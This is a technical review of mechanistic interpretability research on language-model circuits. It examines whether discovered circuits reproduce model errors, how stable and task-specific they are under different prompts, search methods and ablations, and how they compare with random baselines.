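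The calculation also uses a method from physics that considers many copies of the model fitted to the same data. It assumes that any two copies are equally similar, which is called replica symmetry and may be wrong if training has many unrelated solutions. Mathematicians have proved this assumption for simpler problems, but not for this one. It is least reliable with weak regularisation, where the noise-fitting phase appears, so the evidence for that phase depends heavily on the simulations.

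It isn't clear what α would be for a language model. Dividing 60,000 sequences by the 512 entries in the small BERT's residual stream gives 117, but each sequence contains many words to predict, and each head has far more than 512 weights. Catteau and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with models of several sizes to see how the threshold scales. They also suggest replacing early stopping with explicit regularisation and training every model until it stops improving. If syntactic heads still emerged at the same dataset size under different training methods, the amount of data would explain their emergence more convincingly than the course of training.

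## Whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes

A circuit that explains an inaccurate model should make the same errors as the model when researchers ablate everything else. Researchers seldom check this. They usually test how much of the model's average performance a circuit preserves, and a circuit can pass that test while giving right answers where the model gives wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in models whose accuracy ranges from just over half to almost perfect.

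### Two kinds of agreement

For each task they fixed a list of candidate answers. On IOI the candidates are the two names in the sentence, and on the docstring task they are the right argument and 13 wrong ones. The model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit, and the circuit's choice is defined in the same way. Two scores then compare the choices:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

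Here *y* is the right answer, and the two ŷs are the answers given by the circuit *C* and the model *M*. The first score is agreement on prompts the model answers correctly. The second is error agreement, which requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. A right answer or a different wrong answer counts as a disagreement.

The share of a model's errors that a circuit reproduces is hard to interpret without the share of right answers it reproduces, and vice versa. In indirect object identification (IOI), a circuit that always named the subject of the sentence would reproduce all of the model's errors and none of its right answers. A circuit that guessed at random would reproduce about 50% of each with two candidate answers, and about 7% of each with 14.

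A circuit can have a high overall agreement score without reproducing any of the model's errors. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that reproduced all of its right answers and none of its errors would still agree with it 99.1% of the time.

### Results on IOI and docstrings

The researchers tested the published circuits for both tasks and several circuits that automated methods had found. ACDC tries removing edges one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the model's output. Edge Pruning trains an on-off gate for every edge. The researchers ran ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG with the KL divergence from the model's own output as the loss, so the search did not explicitly reward right answers. The table shows the results with mean ablation, and *F* is normalised faithfulness.

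| Task and circuit | Size | *F* | Agreement on correct prompts | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, published circuit | 8 heads | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, small ACDC circuit | 52 edges | 0.99 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
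| Docstring, larger ACDC circuit | 129 edges | 0.73 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

All four IOI circuits have an error agreement below the 50% expected from guessing, so they tend to correct the model's errors. This makes them worse explanations than if their answers were unrelated to those errors. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of GPT-2 small's edges, gives the right name on most of the prompts the model gets wrong.

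The docstring model chose the wrong argument on 35% of the test prompts. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced a slightly larger share of these errors than of the right answers, and with 14 candidates, the matching errors are unlikely to be due to chance. It also had the lowest *F* of the four docstring circuits. A researcher who chose between these circuits by faithfulness would have picked the published circuit, which had the highest *F* but reproduced the fewest errors. With optimal ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 89.9% of the right answers and 60.0% of the errors, so one circuit can account for most of both.

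The scores depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same for faithfulness in general. With resample ablation, the published IOI circuit's error agreement rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the ablation added noise, so the higher error agreement is weak evidence that the circuit contains the cause of the errors. On docstrings, resample ablation narrowed the published circuit's gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, mostly because the circuit gave fewer right answers.

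### How ablation can make a circuit too accurate

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) traced one way for a circuit to outperform its model. They ran the 26-head IOI circuit on sentences in which both names occur twice, for example by adding a remark that Mary was happy just before "John gave a drink to". Removing repeated names and outputting the one that is left cannot solve these prompts, because neither name is left. GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 on these, while the circuit's was 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17.

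Much of the difference comes from S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", so it gets conflicting information about which name to avoid. The circuit includes duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", mean ablation replaces their outputs with averages, which removes the information that misleads the full model, namely that "Mary" is also repeated. Head 8.6 then attends mainly to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

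### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adds

IOI and docstrings are artificial tasks. To study more varied prompts and larger models, Zhang and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for comparing interpretability methods. It covers IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, a collection of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so researchers can compare methods on the same inputs. They can also submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which evaluates them on prompts that nobody outside the project has seen.

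MIB scores a method on circuits of many sizes. If *F*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-F(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the model's performance, including improvements. A method whose circuits had an *F* of 1.4 at every size would have a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD when the goal is to explain everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

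In practice, MIB excludes most weak models. Mueller and colleagues argue that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful. The circuit results cover only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB. This threshold excludes Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, where they score 59% and 58%. A separate part of MIB, which tests where models represent particular concepts, drops every prompt that the model answers incorrectly.

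Zhang and colleagues also used MIB's data to study these excluded cases. Gemma got 430 of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge questions in the discovery set wrong (38.4%), so the data used to find the circuit contained many errors. On the test questions, the circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of its right ones. Both rates are far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the gap between them shows that the rarity of errors cannot be the only reason circuits miss them.

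The same series of Gemma circuits has a CMD of 0.055, where zero is a perfect match and random circuits usually score about 0.7. CMD misses the errors partly because it weights each circuit size by how much of the range it covers, so all circuits with up to 1% of the edges together account for about 1% of the score. CMD also depends on an average logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. The corrupted ARC prompts used here replace letters with numbers, so the comparison might be between "B" and "2". The logit difference can be large and positive even when the model ranks "C" above "B" and gets the question wrong.

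### Giving the errors more weight

If a search includes too few errors, researchers can give them more weight. In a separate IOI experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the 100,000 IOI test prompts, this would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar trade-off, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

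Changing the output worked better for one weak model, Qwen on ARC-Challenge. The researchers added a fixed amount to each answer letter's logit in a circuit with about 2% of the edges. On 169 validation questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct prompts rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. This may be because Qwen favours certain letters whatever the question, and the circuit had lost this preference. If so, some of the model's errors would have little to do with how well its heads process the question. But the correction does not identify the components that produce the preference.

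### Errors as close calls

Wrong answers may also be harder to reproduce because their logits lead the alternatives by less. If ablation shifted every logit difference by a random amount of up to 1 in either direction, a right answer with a lead of 3.5 would always stay on top, but a wrong answer with a lead of 0.3 might not. The circuit would then reproduce a smaller share of the errors than of the right answers, even though ablation affected both in the same way.

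To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt the model answered correctly, matching the top answer's lead over the second to within 0.1 logits. On some tasks this removed the gap between right answers and errors. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, the circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, 46.7% of the matched right answers and 54.9% of the errors. With at most 122 errors to compare, the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, a gap of 15 to 21 points remained for circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

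Matching changed the results much less for the published IOI circuit. With mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the errors. The circuit must shift close decisions towards the right name, because random disturbance would flip narrow right answers about as often as narrow wrong ones.

That could happen if the circuit raised the right name's lead on every prompt, which may partly explain the results for the ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits, whose *F* is above 1. But the published circuit's average lead is slightly smaller than the model's. Its leads on individual prompts may instead be closer to the average. The omitted heads' outputs no longer vary with the names and objects in a sentence, so the circuit processes an unusual prompt more like a typical one, and on typical prompts GPT-2 small clearly favors the right name. The errors would then come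 from what the omitted heads contribute on individual prompts.

### Restoring 63 pieces of the model

To find those contributions, the researchers extended the published IOI circuit. It includes each head only at certain positions, such as a name mover at the final "to". A head at one position is called a node. Combining all 144 heads with 25 position rules gives 3,600 nodes, of which 26 were already in the circuit. The search could add any of the other 3,574, and it scored each extended circuit *C* by

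$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\big[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big]_+ - \lambda P$$

where *C*₀ is the original circuit, *P* is the average number of added head outputs per prompt, and λ is a small cost for each. The bracket counts only when it is positive. An extension that lowered agreement on correct prompts by 1.5 points would exceed the tolerance of 0.5 by 1 point and lose 8 points, so it would need to reproduce at least 8 points more of the errors to be worthwhile.

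At each step, the researchers used gradients to find promising nodes, then measured their exact effects, singly and in groups. They also removed nodes that contributed little. They tested the final 63-node extension on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Agreement on correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With a fixed bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
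| With the 63 selected nodes | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The extension reproduced 137 more errors than the published circuit but lost 106 right answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' set tolerance.

The fixed bias tests whether the extension merely makes the circuit favour the wrong name more often. The bias was set to make the circuit lose as many right answers as the extension does. It reproduced few of GPT-2 small's errors, so the added nodes must help to identify the particular prompts on which the model fails.

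Random extensions with a matching structure raised error agreement to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring almost any heads evidently brings the circuit somewhat closer to the model, but no random set came near the selected one. With resample ablation, the selected nodes raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct prompts from 91.4% to 97.7%, and added noise could not have raised both.

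### How working heads copy the wrong name

One of the recovered errors is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Courtney". The published circuit answers "Sara". Patching experiments on the 137 recovered errors suggest that the model usually goes wrong as follows:

1. Heads that the published circuit omits carry information about the object, here "bone", to the final "to".
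2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the information stored at the second "Courtney".
3. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, which now match "Courtney" more strongly.
4. The name movers attend to "Courtney" and copy it.

To test the later steps, the researchers took only the altered signal that the S-inhibition heads read from the subject's second mention and patched it into the name movers' queries in the published circuit. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts, although its own heads had not changed.

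To test the object's role, they replaced what the added heads read from it with what the heads would have read from the word "snack", keeping the rest of the sentence and the attention weights the same. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object acts largely but not entirely through these heads. The experiment does not show why a bone has this effect.

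A second route to the wrong name starts in the first layer, where five heads (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) write to the residual stream at the right name's position. MLPs transform the result, which alters the keys that the name movers match against their queries. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the right name less, while the negative name movers retrieve it more and lower its logit. Patching only these keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Patching the keys at the subject's two positions reproduced none. Since the first route reproduced 120 errors, at least 18 can be reproduced by either route.

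Wang and colleagues did not look for this second route. They traced only the queries because they expected the keys to contain little information about the task, given that the right name comes early in the sentence. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in their circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the subject's second mention. A circuit can therefore include a head but omit something it does elsewhere in the sentence.

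These errors can occur even when every head has a precise function. The name movers still copy the name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads still steer that attention, but their inputs direct it to the wrong name. A weaker model with the same arrangement could make many more errors. Ablation would then show the name movers contributing to wrong answers, and a researcher might conclude that they were poorly specialised. A circuit chosen for its average score could leave out the misleading inputs to these heads and make it look as though the model should have succeeded.

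*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an error circuit differently, as a small set of MLP units that can be suppressed to correct a model's failures without changing its right answers.

### The object word in other studies

The simple account of IOI gives the object no role, but two other studies also found that it matters. Most of the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded came from prompts about "the keys". In those cases, some other word outscored the right name. Zhang and colleagues would not count that alone as an error, so these failures may have a different cause.

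uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the output of the published circuit differs most from that of the model. They used resample ablation and measured the KL divergence for a million combinations of original and corrupted prompts. When the two prompts shared the same place and object, the average divergence was 0.59, but the worst case was 8.83. Prompts in which someone gives a "kiss" or a "necklace" did especially badly. After a sentence about Brandon and Rachel having fun at a garden, followed by "Rachel gave a kiss to", the model correctly preferred "Brandon", while the circuit strongly preferred "Rachel".

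In these worst cases the model is right and the circuit is wrong, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues studied. Heads outside the circuit seem to improve the model's answers for some objects and worsen them for others. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these parts of the model are inactive until a romantic object appears, but they did not trace them.

### Limits of the evidence

The detailed explanation covers one circuit in one model, GPT-2 small, which is right on more than 99% of the IOI prompts. Nobody has traced the errors of Gemma or Qwen on ARC-Challenge in the same way, so the claim that misled but specialised heads cause many of a weak model's errors is an extrapolation. The extended circuit did not recover 56 of the 225 errors in the final IOI test. The researchers traced 137 errors that the extension had recovered, and these may be the easiest to explain with attention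 heads. The search kept the MLPs active throughout.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors without capturing their cause. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the omitted heads' outputs with values taken from prompts that the model gets wrong. This raised error agreement on IOI, but adding a constant to the subject's logit raised it at least as much, with about the same loss of right answers. They therefore recommend reporting both kinds of agreement at several circuit sizes, and treat error agreement as a necessary test that a wrong explanation can still pass.

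## Whether a circuit is stable, specific and better than a random one

A circuit that reproduces a model's right and wrong answers may be only one of many that do, and the model may need the same components for every other task. This matters most when researchers compare an accurate model with an inaccurate one. If the two models' circuits differ, the reason might be the choice of prompts, the search method or the size of the circuits rather than how the models work.

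### Whether the same components recur

Researchers usually average each component's importance over many prompts, which hides whether individual prompts rely on the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, consisting of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit *S* contains every component that appears in at least a share *P* of these individual circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of an individual circuit that belongs to *S*:

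$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. With *P* at 50%, the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67%.

Across six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, median reuse at this setting was 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLPs but only 3.9% for circuits of individual MLP neurons.

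High reuse does not mean that a model can do the task. The researchers also followed OLMo-2-1B through ten checkpoints, counting a component as reused only if it appeared in at least 95% of the individual circuits. Reuse peaked in the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, when the model was still near chance on addition, science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours. From about 400 billion tokens until the final training phase, reuse ranged from 0% to 26%.

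An attribution method ranks components even if the model has no useful mechanism, and a barely trained model may respond to every prompt through the same few components. High reuse of components across prompts is therefore not by itself evidence that they have clear roles. In OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest when the model could do very little, and it fell as the model learned.

IOI was an exception because its accuracy was not near chance. The necessity of its largest circuit was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training phase, then fell to between 9% and 13% after the final phase. Necessity compares the circuit with a random set of components, so the fall could mean either that the circuit mattered less or that removing random components did more damage.

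The recurring parts of a circuit may also have little to do with the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the IOI prompts, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A weak model could therefore share the recurring features with a strong one but lack the features that select the right name.

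### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

To test specificity, the researchers removed one task's circuit and measured the loss on another task. The specificity gap for task *A* is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where the first term is the accuracy lost on *A* without its own circuit, and the sum covers the losses on *A* without each other task's circuit. *T* is the set of tasks. For heads and MLPs, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points. For neurons it was 29.4 points, so neuron circuits are much more specific, although they vary more from prompt to prompt.

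In the Gemma models, much of the overlap follows from the number of MLPs in each circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. On average, 23.7 of these are MLPs for addition and 22.2 for IOI, so an addition circuit and an IOI circuit must share at least about 20 MLPs. Removing either circuit disables most of the model's MLPs, which would damage performance on almost any task. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads and overlap less, but their specificity gaps are also close to zero.

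In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks' circuits include the same 14 MLPs and three heads. One of these heads, 15.18, directs 47% of its attention to the names in IOI prompts and 34% to the digits in addition problems. It might collect relevant information across tasks, although attention patterns alone can't establish this. The addition circuit also has a more task-specific part. When the components that were in this circuit but not in another task's circuit were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

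A large drop in accuracy after ablation therefore isn't enough to show that an accurate model has a mechanism for the task that an inaccurate model lacks, since the ablated components might support everything the accurate model does. A small specificity gap in an inaccurate model is also hard to interpret, because its accuracy has little room to fall. Gemma 2 2B Instruct, for example, is only 7 points above chance on Boolean logic.

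### Different samples, phrasings and methods

Researchers first worried about the scores used in circuit tests. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that these scores depend on the type of ablation. If researchers ablate an accurate and an inaccurate model in different ways, the difference between their scores may come entirely from the ablations.

In the same year, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind. Such tests can show that a weak model's circuit performs well enough to be worth comparing with a strong model's.

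*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that the tests of Shi and colleagues take the circuit as fixed, so they don't show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different one. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same prompts, reran the whole search each time, and found that the circuits changed considerably. Even when they measured each edge's effect exactly instead of estimating it, the effects in GPT-2 small varied widely between IOI prompts.

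They recommend reporting how much circuits vary under resampling, which would be especially useful for comparing checkpoints. If two samples of prompts give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.5 at the same checkpoint, then an index of 0.5 between an early, inaccurate checkpoint and a late, accurate one is no evidence that the mechanism changed.

The phrasing of the prompts can matter even more than the sample. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

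This creates a problem for studies that keep only correct answers. An accurate model may answer every template correctly, while an inaccurate one answers only some correctly. Filtering then leaves the two models with different mixtures of templates, so their circuits could differ even if both process each template in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models template by template.

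Normalised faithfulness is unstable for weak models because its denominator is small, and Wu and colleagues also found this problem on individual prompts. Extreme scores tended to occur on prompts where the model's own response was small. A weak model has more of these prompts, so a poor average score does not show that its circuit is worse.

Two search methods can find different circuits even with the same model and prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its experiments with relevance patching, which resembles EAP-IG but replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

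In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI under 15,840 combinations of seven settings, including the ablation method, the output score and the search objective. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers. Low accuracy can't explain this disagreement, since GPT-2 small is almost perfect on IOI. If one study places a strong model's circuit in late layers and another places a weak model's circuit in early layers, the difference may therefore come entirely from the settings.

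### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Researchers can test whether a difference between two circuits matters by running each circuit on the other's prompts. Makou and colleagues did this for a task in which the model reads random words, sees the first few again, and must continue the sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the answer is "D". They used five sets of words, four grouped by frequency in the training data and one that mixed all four groups. For each set, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

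The circuits looked specialised for word frequency because two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. To test this, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that ACDC had found for only one band. If those extra edges performed a computation specific to that band, they should have improved accuracy much more on that band than on the other conditions. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models. Transfer efficiency is the accuracy gain on other conditions divided by the gain on the circuit's own condition.

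| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's accuracy | 30% to 67% | at least 93% |
| Overlap of repeated searches on one band | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Overlap expected by chance at that circuit size | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gain on the circuit's own condition | 12.2 points | 75.6 points |
| Gain on the other conditions | 9.9 points | 73.3 points |
| Gain from as many random edges | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |
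| Transfer efficiency | 81% | 97% |

A circuit's advantage on its own condition is 2.3 points in both models. Pythia-70m has a lower transfer efficiency because it gains less overall, so the lower percentage does not show that the weaker model has more specialised edges. When the researchers used zero ablation, the advantage fell to about a point or less in all five models.

Circuits from repeated searches overlap more in Pythia-70m than in Pythia-1.4b, but more of that overlap is due to chance because the Pythia-70m circuits keep 31% of all edges, compared with 3% in Pythia-1.4b. Relative to chance, the larger model's circuits agree much more. Neither the higher overlap nor the lower transfer efficiency in the small model shows whether its components have clearer or vaguer roles than the large model's.

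The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another to see whether the model would give the first prompt's answer. This worked 46.6% of the time in Pythia-70m and about 97% of the time in Pythia-1.4b, whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones. These rates roughly matched each model's normal accuracy on the same prompts, so the lower figure for Pythia-70m reflects its low accuracy and is not evidence that it represents common and rare words in incompatible ways.

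A test that finds no functional difference is only useful if it could have found one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLPs. In these six, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%. The seventh model was also at least 99% accurate on both rules but did not separate them as clearly, so high accuracy does not guarantee this separation.

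Mahale disputes that different circuits usually do the same thing. IOI circuits found with different settings agreed in their behaviour hardly more often than chance. This is compatible with the result of Makou and colleagues, who varied the words but kept the search settings fixed, and whose circuits nearly all preserved most of the model's accuracy. By contrast, a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and many of these may have been too small to do the task. Different edges can carry out the same mechanism, but researchers have to test this for each pair of circuits.

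### Testing components or connections

A test of components is more lenient than a test of edges. If a circuit contains even one edge from a head, a component test leaves all of that head's outgoing edges intact. Components in Pythia-1.4b have about 200 outgoing edges on average, so the test may preserve many edges that the search had removed.

Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the edges common to all five conditions with keeping every outgoing connection of the same components. In Pythia-1.4b, the shared edges alone gave about 12% accuracy, and keeping all the outgoing connections raised it by 85 points. In Pythia-70m the increase was only 22 points, partly because the full model is much less accurate. Testing whole components could therefore suggest that the stronger model has a compact, nearly complete circuit and the weaker one does not, when the stronger model just benefits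 more from connections outside the circuit.

Component tests can show that a head matters, which is often what researchers want to know, but they can't show that the particular connections in a diagram are sufficient.

### Several answers to the same search

A search may also have more than one correct result. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that more than one algorithm could perfectly match the internal computation of a very small network, and that researchers could locate the same algorithm in several parts of the network. Makou and colleagues add that the number of valid explanations in that study grew dramatically with network size. So finding more circuits in a large, accurate model than in a small, inaccurate one wouldn't show that the large model's components have less definite roles.

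Confidence can have a similar effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

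For many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the finding is exploratory.

A low-confidence model may appear to have more independent mechanisms only because its answers are easier to change. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 logit, whatever the lead is. If the lead is 3, any four neurons can reverse it, so the 12 can be split into three groups that each suffice. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap.

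### Random circuits and random models

Comparing a circuit with random ones of the same size shows whether its accuracy is due to more than its size. Every circuit that Makou and colleagues found, including those from Pythia-70m, was more accurate than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. Low accuracy in the full model therefore did not mean that its circuit was arbitrary.

Random circuits have to be the same size as the discovered ones, and the results also have to be compared separately at each size. Mahale converted each circuit into a short description of its size and main location, then counted how often two descriptions differed. Over all sizes together, the discovered circuits disagreed on 73% of pairs and the random ones on 68%, which made the search look worse than chance. But random circuits with at least 1,000 edges touch every head and MLP, so they all get the same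 description. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed on 27% of pairs and the random ones on 42%. Circuits from weak and strong models often differ in size, so the same reversal could occur when comparing them.

Even if removing the chosen components does more damage than removing random ones, that doesn't show what the chosen ones contribute. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons apparently supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, whichever city is correct. So if removing such neurons did more damage in an accurate model than in an inaccurate one,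 that wouldn't show that the accurate model's neurons store more facts about capitals.

A stricter control uses a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The paper proposes applying the same interpretability method to many randomised copies of a model and computing

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

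where *B* is the number of random models. If none of 99 random models matches the real one, *p* is 0.01. For an inaccurate model, this tests whether an apparently clear circuit reflects anything the model has learned. It could also help to explain the early OLMo-2-1B checkpoints. If randomised copies had equally high reuse, the architecture or the attribution method would be enough to produce it.

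*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why such a control is needed. It applies sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights and finds features that look meaningful by automatic scores. The result is about features, not circuits, and the paper does not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. But a high average score would not show that an inaccurate model had learned as many useful features as an accurate one, or even that it had learned any.
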